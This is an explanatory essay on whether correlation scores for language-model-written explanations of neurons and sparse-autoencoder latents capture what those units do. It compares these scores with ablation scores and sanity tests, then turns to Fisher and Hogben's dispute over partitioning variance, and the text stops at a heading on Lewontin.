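# Does a high correlation score mean that an explanation captures what a unit in a neural network does?

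## How explanations of units are written and scored

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to describe the internal parts of another. A researcher picks a component and collects passages of text that strongly activate it. A language model then writes a short explanation of what the passages have in common. To check the explanation, a language model uses it to predict where the component will be active in other passages, and the researcher computes how closely the predictions match the recorded activity.

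Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report that the same procedure now underlies most evaluations of the interpretability of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's activity into parts. Researchers use the scores to compare autoencoders, but they disagree about whether a high score is evidence only that the explanation picks out the texts on which the component is active, or also of what the component contributes to the model's output.

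### Neurons, latents and their two sides

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The model's layers work in sequence, each computing something from the list and adding the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into one number, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that entry is as the next token.

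Part of each layer consists of neurons. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of them in each of its 48 layers. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which gives its activation, a single number for each token. It then multiplies a second set of weights by that activation and adds the product to the residual stream. With $x$ for the residual stream at one token, and leaving out a normalisation step,

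$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the residual stream} = a\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

A neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ determine which texts activate it. Its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ determine what its activity adds to the residual stream, and the later layers determine the effect of that addition. The formula allows any input weights to be paired with any output weights.

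Many neurons are awkward to explain because they are active in several unrelated kinds of context. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, started from the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons at once. On that hypothesis the thing to explain is a direction in the model's activity, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. It is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activity from a few pieces at a time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write it as follows, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activity at a token:

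$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns the layer's activity into $m$ new numbers, and the function ReLU replaces every negative one with zero. Each $f_i$ is the activation of one latent. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activation. There are far more latents than the layer has dimensions. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{\phi}$ and the total activation, so on any one token nearly all latents are zero. Researchers hope that each active latent stands for a single concept.

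The word "unit" covers both neurons and latents. A latent has the same two sides as a neuron. Its row of the encoder matrix $W$ determines when it is active, and its decoder direction $d_i$ is what it writes into the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues made the two directions identical in their SAEs, in part because they expected the direction that detects a concept to match the direction that defines it. Zhang and Wang's equations allow them to differ. Even when the directions are identical, a latent's effect on the output depends on what later layers do with the vector. Because an SAE is separate from the model, a latent's effect means the effect of the portion of the layer's activity that the latent accounts for.

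The input and output sides agree for one latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined by hand. It is active almost only on apostrophes, with some weaker activity on other punctuation. When they removed the latent's contribution from the residual stream, the logit that fell most was the one for "s", the token that follows an apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's". An input description of this latent would be "apostrophes", and someone who had only that description could guess the output description, "makes a following 's' more likely".

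A unit's function cannot always be guessed from a description of the inputs that activate it. In its summary of the 2023 work, OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences, and the input description would be the same in both cases. EleutherAI, an open research group, described a latent whose effect is easier to describe than its inputs. It is active on various function words and punctuation marks in which the explaining model found no pattern, but the tokens that its direction promotes most are "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. EleutherAI calls such units output features and contrasts them with input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. It adds that the boundary is blurry, since a unit that looks like an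 input feature may have important effects that the explainer cannot capture.

### Explain, simulate, compare

The 2023 procedure uses three models: an explainer, a simulator and the subject, whose neurons need explaining. GPT-2 XL was the subject, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

The explainer first sees evidence of what activates the neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, reports that the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and took the 20 with the highest activations, having found that strongly activating texts led to better explanations than random ones. Cunningham and colleagues followed the same protocol for SAE latents. They took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the latent's activation on every token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then gave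 GPT-4 five of the top 20 fragments, with the rescaled activation for each token, and asked it to suggest when the latent is active. GPT-4 typically answers with a phrase.

The simulator then receives this phrase and a new passage, without the activations. For each token, it predicts an activation on the same scale of 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If it gives 0 a probability of 10%, 1 a probability of 70% and 2 a probability of 20%, the simulated activation is 1.1. This requires the simulator's token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4 at the time, so Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

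The last step is to compute the correlation between the simulated and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues report the results for the first five latents in one of their SAEs, in arbitrary order, and these give a fair idea of what the scores look like in practice.

| Explanation by GPT-4 (shortened) | Correlation score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
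| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and OpenAI says that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 neurons from the release and found a mean score of 0.160. Doubts about what a high score means therefore concern a small, selected group of neurons.

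Later pipelines follow the same steps with different models, prompts and examples, and they mostly explain SAE latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. Their prompt marks the active tokens with delimiters within running text, whereas the 2023 prompt listed tokens and numbers line by line. They also drew examples from the whole range of a latent's activations. They found that explanations based only on the top examples are concise and specific but miss much of the weaker activity, while examples from the whole range can make explanations too broad. Their setup costs about $200 for a million explanations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes other groups that have trained smaller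 models for the task. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, includes explanations that GPT-5 wrote from prompts in the 2023 format.

The scoring has changed too, mainly because simulating every token takes a lot of compute. Many pipelines now use detection or fuzzing, in which the scorer gives a yes-or-no verdict on a whole passage (detection) or on marked tokens (fuzzing). SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a score of this type, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen passages for which the judge correctly predicts whether the latent is active. The correlation score is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for neurons with several meanings, defines its score as the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text. All these scores measure how well an explanation predicts the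 unit's activation.

### Correlation and variance explained

Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the real activations on the $N$ tokens of the test passages and $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_N$ the simulated ones, with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

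The correlation score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The sums run over all tokens of all test passages together, and Chen notes that the 2023 code computes the score the same way. A simulator's score therefore rises both when it picks the right tokens within a passage and when it predicts more activity in the right passages.

Variance explained is a different quantity:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \hat{a}_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}.$$

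The numerator measures how far the real activations are from the predictions, and the denominator measures how far they are from their own mean. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean on every token scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

A passage of four tokens can show how far $r$ and $R^2$ can differ. Suppose the real activations are (0, 0, 0, 10) and the simulated ones are (0, 0, 0, 2). The means are 2.5 and 0.5. The numerator of $r$ is $3 \times (-2.5)(-0.5) + 7.5 \times 1.5 = 15$, and the denominator is $\sqrt{75} \times \sqrt{3} = 15$, so $r$ is exactly 1. The simulated activation is on the right token but is too low by 8, so $R^2$ is $1 - 64/75$, or about 0.15. If the simulated activation on that token were 30, $r$ would still be 1, but $R^2$ would be about −4.3.

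A good reason to prefer $r$ here is that a simulator's choice of scale doesn't lower the score. Its scale of 0 to 10 is arbitrary and has no fixed relation to the size of a unit's real activations, which the simulator has no way to determine. Multiplying all the simulated values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves $r$ unchanged.

If a researcher corrects the scale by fitting the best straight line from simulated to real activations and uses the fitted values as predictions, $R^2$ on those same tokens equals $r^2$, the square of the correlation score. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the explanation, with its scale corrected, accounts for 64% of the variance in the unit's activation, while a score of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3%. These percentages describe the variance in one sample of tokens, so they depend on how that sample was chosen.

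### Which texts go into the test

Scoring an explanation on random text is difficult because most units are active very rarely. Zhang and Wang discuss a hypothetical latent that is active on about 0.01% of tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent on 640 tokens. For this hypothetical latent, a random sample of that size would contain 0.064 active tokens on average, and if active tokens fall independently, about 94 samples in 100 would contain none. When every real activation in the sample is zero, the denominator of $r$ is also zero and the score is undefined.

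Top-and-random sampling is the usual way to avoid this problem. The test set mixes passages that strongly activate the unit with passages drawn at random. Cunningham and colleagues use five highly activating fragments that the explainer has not seen and five random fragments from the rest of the corpus. The random fragments must show some variation in activation. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for this sampling, from the 2023 work. No short explanation will predict all the activity of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and a test that emphasizes the strongest activations shows how well the method would do without that difficulty.

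Paulo and colleagues describe mixing top and random passages as the standard in the literature. They acknowledge that oversampling the top passages introduces bias, and they attribute the method's popularity to cost, since it gives steadier scores from few examples. Cunningham and colleagues say that random fragments would ultimately be preferable with a large enough sample. When they rescored their latents on random fragments alone, the scores were significantly lower, as Bills and colleagues had also found, but the latents still beat the alternatives, including directions chosen at random. A score such as 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which passages were used, because a unit is active far more often in a top-and-random sample than in ordinary text.

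### Evidence from changing a unit

The pipeline produces only observational evidence, because researchers run the subject model on texts and record what happens without changing anything inside it. The alternative is to intervene by setting a unit's activation to a chosen value and observing how the output changes.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another text. If the logit for "s" drops when a researcher ablates the apostrophe latent, the latent was helping to produce that "s" in the passages tested.

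Steering instead adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the model's internal activity while the model generates text. A researcher who steers with the pronoun latent would check whether the model writes "she" and "her" more often.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a score based on intervention, the ablation score, which measures how well the model's output is preserved when simulated activations replace real ones. It takes a lot of compute, so they relied mostly on the correlation. According to OpenAI's summary, one limitation of the explanations is that they describe a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text and leave out its downstream effects.

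The formula for $r$ uses only the unit's real and simulated activations. It does not include a neuron's output weights, a latent's decoder direction, the later layers or the logits. A correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore shows that an explanation predicts the unit's activations well, but it does not directly measure how the unit affects the model's output.

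## The case that a high score is good evidence of function

A defender of the correlation score can argue that a high score is good evidence of function even though the formula doesn't include the unit's effects. A neuron passes on to later layers only its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, and a latent does the same with its decoder direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the text determines only how much of the vector the neuron adds.

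Suppose that a simulator with the explanation could predict the unit's activation exactly on every token of every text. Let $a(x)$ be the real activations on a text $x$, $\hat a(x)$ the simulated ones, and $c(x)$ everything else that the later layers receive. The later layers compute some function $F$ of these, so

$$\hat a(x) = a(x) \text{ for every } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(\hat a(x), c(x)) = F(a(x), c(x)) \text{ for every } x.$$

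A researcher could replace the neuron's activation with the simulator's prediction without ever changing the model's output, however complicated $F$ is.

No real explanation predicts this well, so the defence also requires that an explanation which gets most of the activation right preserves most of the effect. The ablation score directly measures how much it preserves.

### Replacing a unit with its simulation

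To compute the score, a researcher runs the subject model three times on each text. The first run is unmodified and gives the model's next-token probabilities $m(x)$. In the second run, the simulated activations replace those of neuron $n$, which gives $m(x, n=s(x))$. In the third, the neuron's average activation $\mu$ replaces its real activation on every token. As Atkinson and Feucht set it out, the score is

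$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens of the text. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The numerator is the divergence caused by replacing the neuron's activations with simulated ones. The denominator is the divergence caused by holding the neuron at its average activation, which removes all the information about the text that the neuron could pass to later layers. The score is 1 if the simulation leaves the output unchanged, 0 if it changes the output as much as the constant does, and negative if it changes the output more.

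Unlike the correlation, the ablation score depends on the simulator's arbitrary scale. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give the correction that Bills and colleagues applied. It replaces each simulated activation $\hat a_t$ with

$$\tilde a_t = \bar a + r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_{\hat a}}\,(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a}),$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{\hat a}$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated activations. This is the best-fitting straight line from simulated to real activations, so it makes the variance explained as large as any rescaling can.

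Atkinson and Feucht call the ablation score the gold standard of the 2023 work, and they report that Bills and colleagues found correlation, which takes much less compute, to be a reasonable proxy for it. A researcher can record the activations of all 307,200 neurons in one run of GPT-2 XL over a text, then use that record to compute a correlation for any of them. An ablation score needs separate runs for each neuron.

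### When the ablation score equals r²

The proxy is exact under two conditions. The first is that the output responds to the unit with one constant slope, so that changing the activation by $\delta$ changes the output by $\beta\delta$ on every token. The second is that the damage is the square of the change in output. With the rescaled simulation, the ablation score is then

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t \beta^2(\tilde a_t - a_t)^2}{\sum_t \beta^2(\bar a - a_t)^2} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\tilde a_t - a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}.$$

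The slope cancels, and the right-hand side is the variance explained by the rescaled simulation. Expanding the square with the formula for $\tilde a_t$ gives a mean squared error of

$$\sigma_a^2 - 2r^2\sigma_a^2 + r^2\sigma_a^2 = \sigma_a^2(1 - r^2),$$

and dividing by the variance $\sigma_a^2$ leaves an ablation score of exactly $r^2$. Under these conditions, an explanation with a correlation score of 0.9 preserves 81% of the unit's effect.

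Squared damage is a fair approximation to the real score, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of the difference between them. Suppose a unit shifts the logits by its activation times a fixed list of numbers $v$, one for each entry in the vocabulary. For a small error in the activation, the divergence at token $t$ is then about

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,\text{Var}_{p_t}(v)\,(\tilde a_t - a_t)^2,$$

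where $\text{Var}_{p_t}(v)$ is the variance of the numbers in $v$, weighted by the probabilities the model gives each entry. Writing $w_t$ for this variance, and ignoring the unit's influence on later tokens, the ablation score becomes

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t(\tilde a_t - a_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t(a_t - \bar a)^2}.$$

This is variance explained, with each token weighted in proportion to how strongly the output responds to the unit there. Even with unequal weights, the score equals $r^2$ if the weights are unrelated to the size of the explanation's errors and to how far the activation is from its mean. Correlation is therefore a reasonable proxy as long as the explanation's errors are no worse on the tokens where the unit matters.

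### How a score of 0.99 can miss the whole effect

If the mistakes do fall on those tokens, the two scores can come apart completely. Take a sample of 1,000 tokens in which a unit has activation 0 on 900 and activation 10 on the other 100. An explanation correctly predicts 10 on 99 of the active tokens, but it predicts 0 on the last one. It also predicts 0 on all the inactive tokens. Dividing all activations by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged and makes the arithmetic simpler:

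$$r = \frac{0.099 - 0.1 \times 0.099}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}\,\sqrt{0.099 \times 0.901}} \approx 0.994.$$

The square of this is 0.989, so the explanation accounts for almost all the variance in the activation.

Suppose that the output responds to the unit only on the token the explanation missed. The unit's average activation is 1, so mean ablation is wrong by 9 on that token and does damage proportional to 81. The simulation is wrong by 10 and does damage proportional to 100. The ablation score is $1 - 100/81$, or about −0.23, and fitting the scale first hardly changes it. Replacing the unit with the simulation would therefore preserve its effect less well than replacing it with a constant.

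This situation can easily arise in a language model. When the model is already almost certain of the next token, $w_t$ is close to zero and raising that token's logit further changes little. The apostrophe latent raises the logit for "s", but after "let" and an apostrophe the model may already be almost certain that "s" comes next. The latent would matter more where several continuations are plausible.

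The example depends on where the mistake falls. If the explanation missed one of the 100 active tokens at random, it would miss the important one only one time in 100. In the other 99 cases the ablation score would be 1, and the average over all cases would be 0.988, close to the $r^2$ of 0.989. The defence therefore depends on how mistakes and effects are distributed in real models. Mistakes may tend to fall on important tokens, because an explanation describes what most of a unit's contexts have in common and is likely to miss unusual ones, where the model may also be less certain.

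### The two scores in an image classifier

Oikarinen and Weng compared the scores in image classifiers. For the ablation scores, they used the neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They tested the explanations on 10,000 images that had not been used to write them, without oversampling images that strongly activate a neuron. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how likely an image is to show a given concept, as the simulator.

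They scored three existing explanation methods, Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, and two versions of their own method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts such as "dog" and "pet". Their ablation score uses the absolute change in the classifier's loss instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They found a clear quadratic relationship between correlation and ablation score across all the methods and concluded that the correlation score predicts the ablation score.

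The averages also fit the theory fairly well. Damage here is measured as an absolute change rather than a squared one, so if the slope is constant and the errors and activations have distributions of the same shape, the ablation score should be $1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$. For small $r$, this is about $r^2/2$.

| Explanation method | Average correlation | Ablation score predicted from it | Average ablation score |
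|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from labelled data | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

The prediction is very close for the two best methods and too low for the others. Part of the shortfall arises because the mean of $r^2$ over many neurons is larger than the square of the mean $r$. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the scale of each simulation to make the ablation score as high as possible. With the 2023 rescaling, the best average fell to 0.060, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

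This is good evidence for the proxy, but the setting is favourable. In ResNet-50, only an averaging step and one linear layer separate these neurons from the logits, so each neuron affects the logits with a constant slope. A neuron in the middle of a language model acts through many nonlinear layers. The comparison also provides little evidence about scores above 0.9, because Oikarinen and Weng found none that high in convolutional networks such as this one.

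The same relationship makes mediocre scores look worse. Explanations with an average correlation of 0.377 preserve only about 7% of the effect. Oikarinen and Weng note that most of the 2023 explanations of GPT-2 XL also had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text.

Their study also gives a reason to prefer random samples. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. In that network, an explanation could fit a neuron's strongest activations perfectly and still miss most of what the neuron does.

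### Preserving an effect without describing it

An ablation score near 1 shows that the simulated activations can replace the real ones, but not that the explanation describes the neuron's effect. In the second run of the model, the explanation only has to supply the activation. The neuron's output weights and all the later layers are still in place, and they turn the simulated activation into an effect exactly as they would the real one.

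OpenAI's full-stop neuron shows the difference between predicting when a neuron activates and knowing what its activation does. The explanation "active on full stops" predicts the neuron's activation equally well, and gets the same perfect ablation score, whether the neuron signals a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences. Similarly, someone who knows when a relay in a factory closes could operate it by hand and keep the factory running as before without knowing whether the relay starts a pump or rings a bell.

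A high correlation score may be evidence that an explanation preserves a unit's effect when its predictions replace the real activations. The theory and the ResNet-50 results support this claim, provided the mistakes don't concentrate on the important tokens. It is a further claim that a high score is evidence that the explanation describes the effect. Defending that claim also requires the premise that a unit's effect usually follows from what activates it, as it does for the apostrophe latent.

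### Sanity checks on the score

Both claims assume that the correlation score distinguishes a correct input description from one that is slightly too broad or narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested this for 18 metrics that researchers have used or could use to score explanations.

An explanation can be represented as a list of labels recording which inputs contain the concept it names. Two tests of a metric start with a concept that fits a neuron well and damage its labels. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.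 A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score than the original ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units in vision and language models, and on idealised neurons whose activity matches a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of the tests. Only five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU), and area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Metrics such as plain accuracy failed because most concepts are rare, so the score is dominated by the many inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive.

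The correlation passed only with random sampling. With the top-and-random sampling that Bills and colleagues introduced, it failed.

| | Correlation on random inputs | Correlation on top-and-random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Labels Test, real units | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Extra Labels Test, real units | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| Missing Labels Test, idealised neurons | 100% | 100% |
| Extra Labels Test, idealised neurons | 100% | 43.6% |

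Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, and an explanation covers those inputs plus an equal number of others. On a large random sample, the explanation's correlation score is about 0.71, whereas an exact explanation would score 1. But Oikarinen and colleagues' top-and-random sample has only 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. The chance that the random inputs include any that the explanation wrongly covers is about 2.5%, so the explanation scores 1 in most samples. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang, Geiger and colleagues found, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), that explanations with very high 2023 scores were often poor predictors of activity. Researchers can still oversample strong activations if they correct for it when they compute the score.

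In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts were already known. Many were neurons in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They checked how reliably each metric scored correct pairs of neuron and explanation above incorrect ones. The correlation had the highest average, 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. With top-and-random sampling, it scored 0.66.

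These results strongly support the correlation as a measure of input descriptions. They are weaker evidence about function, because the activation of a final-layer "dog" neuron is the classifier's score for "dog", so what the neuron responds to and what it does to the output can't differ. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that such neurons may not resemble those in hidden layers, and that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. They also restrict their work to input descriptions and say that evaluating output descriptions is equally important.

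### Do most neurons have one main job?

The defender's remaining premise is that researchers can usually infer a unit's effect from what activates it. This is more plausible if most units have a single purpose, and several studies from late 2026 suggest that most neurons do.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay on image and language models, Cammarata revisits a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. By its most generous measure, that project had found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open language model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2-4% are not yet understood.

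Cammarata bases the estimate on preliminary audits and warns that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The estimate also mixes activity with function. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic and seemed to have some unrelated functions as well, but closer inspection showed that it was often active where the next word was "boat". The automated tool had missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. Explaining a neuron by what comes next is close to describing its output, so this neuron makes sense as a single unit only when the researcher considers both its input and its output.

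*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined a different Qwen model. It traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance.

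Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this tests only activity. A second test, similar to the ablation score, replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone. In 2023, most explanations preserved almost nothing on random text.

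The 73% is probably the best evidence so far for the substitution claim in a large language model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the influential ones. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, the loss rose by only 2.9%. In ResNet-50, by contrast, weaker activations had most of the influence.

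Their figure comes from a single model, however. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results concern how many neurons matter at once, and the 90% estimate has yet to be tested. They are relevant to replacing neurons with simulations, because an ablation score replaces one neuron at a time, and small errors could add up if simulations replaced thousands together.

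In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is direct evidence that neurons' effects are simple, but not that a description of a neuron's inputs would reveal those effects.

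In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model is recalling the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have nothing obvious in common, and an existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. But the neuron has one main effect on the output, which a researcher would find by reading its output vector.

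To select neurons for steering a model in their applied work, Shone and Dunlap use the passages that activate each neuron, its automated description and a separate readout of its output vector. These neurons steer the model about as well as trained methods do, but the selection used information about both what activates each neuron and what it outputs, so the result doesn't show that the activation description alone would have been enough.

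## The case that a share of variance does not measure causes: Fisher and Lewontin

Squaring a correlation score gives the percentage of variance explained. Geneticists and statisticians have argued since the 1930s over how much such a percentage reveals about causes. Their dispute is about heredity, but critics of the correlation score can use most of the same arguments.

### Fisher's partition of variance

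The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the word "variance" in 1918, in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*. He wanted to divide the differences in a trait such as height among the causes that produce them. He couldn't use standard deviations because they don't add. If one cause alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 and a second, independent cause would produce one of 4, together they produce 5, not 7. Variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, do add. Here 9 + 16 = 25, so Fisher could assign 36% of the variance to the first cause and 64% to the second. The method requires that the causes occur independently and that their effects add.

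Fisher analysed measurements of English families. The heights of brothers had a correlation of 0.54, which he read as 54% of the variance being due to ancestry. He attributed the other 46% to chance in which genes each child inherits from its parents, and concluded that non-heritable causes were very unlikely to account for as much as 5% of the variance. In the same paper, he warned against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", which he thought blurred the difference between an individual and a population.

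A year later he moved to an agricultural research station, where he had to deal with soil and fertiliser as well as heredity. The method he developed there, the analysis of variance, has a term for effects that don't add. Let $Y$ be an individual's phenotype, meaning the trait as measured, and let $\mu$ be its average in the population. Then

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + I + e,$$

where $G$ is the average phenotype of everyone with the same genes and $E$ is the average of everyone in the same environment. The interaction $I$ is whatever a particular combination of genes and environment adds beyond the sum of the two, and $e$ is the remaining individual variation. If genotypes are spread evenly over environments, the variances of the four terms add up to the total. The share that belongs to $G$ is the trait's heritability, in the broad sense of the word.

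This is the same idea as variance explained, but it uses a category instead of a numerical prediction. *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines X as explaining 60% of the variance in Y if the variance among cases with the same X is, on average, 40% of the total.

### Hogben's flies

In 1923 Fisher and W. A. Mackenzie grew twelve varieties of potato under different manures and found no more interaction between variety and manure than chance would produce. Ten years later Lancelot Hogben, an experimental biologist at the London School of Economics, wrote to Fisher to ask what a statement such as "90% of the variance is due to heredity" meant. He asked whether the variance would fall by 10% in a uniform environment, or by 90% if all genetic differences disappeared. Fisher replied that the two were equivalent as long as genotypes and environments were uncorrelated.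 Hogben answered with data on two strains of fruit fly with abnormally small eyes, showing the average number of facets per eye in flies raised at different temperatures.

| Strain | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bar | 189 | 74 |
| Ultra-bar | 52 | 25 |

In a population with equal numbers of all four kinds of fly, the variance is about 3,906. Fisher's method attributes 55% of it to strain, 32% to temperature and 12% to interaction. If all the flies developed at 25 °C, the variance would fall by 85%, to 600. If they all developed at 15 °C, it would rise by 20%, to 4,692, because the strains differ more in the cold. Neither result matches the fall of about a third that someone would expect if they took the 32% as temperature's contribution. Hogben asked which of the two results was supposed to be the contribution of the environment.

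Fisher answered that the interaction would largely vanish on a logarithmic scale, and he was right. Taking logarithms of the facet counts reduces the interaction's share from 12% to 0.5%. He added that nobody had to split up a variance that was hard to divide. In a letter of 1935 he described the importance of such interactions as "possible, but unproved", and pointed out that if they were large, his method would understate the role of genes, since it attributes only the additive part to heredity. Hogben, who thought such interactions were common, published the objection in *Nature and Nurture* (1933) and remarked that experimental physiology had plenty of similar cases.

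Changing the scale works for the flies because low-bar flies have more facets at both temperatures. A new scale can stretch or compress differences, but it can't change which of two numbers is larger. If one genotype has the higher value in one environment and the lower value in another, no such rescaling will remove the interaction.

Tabery (2008), in *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction*, distinguishes Fisher's "biometric" concept of interaction from Hogben's "developmental" one. Fisher saw interaction as a complication in dividing up the differences within a population. Hogben was interested in how an organism develops, and he wanted to study how a particular genotype responds to a particular environment.

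### Lewontin and the norm of reaction

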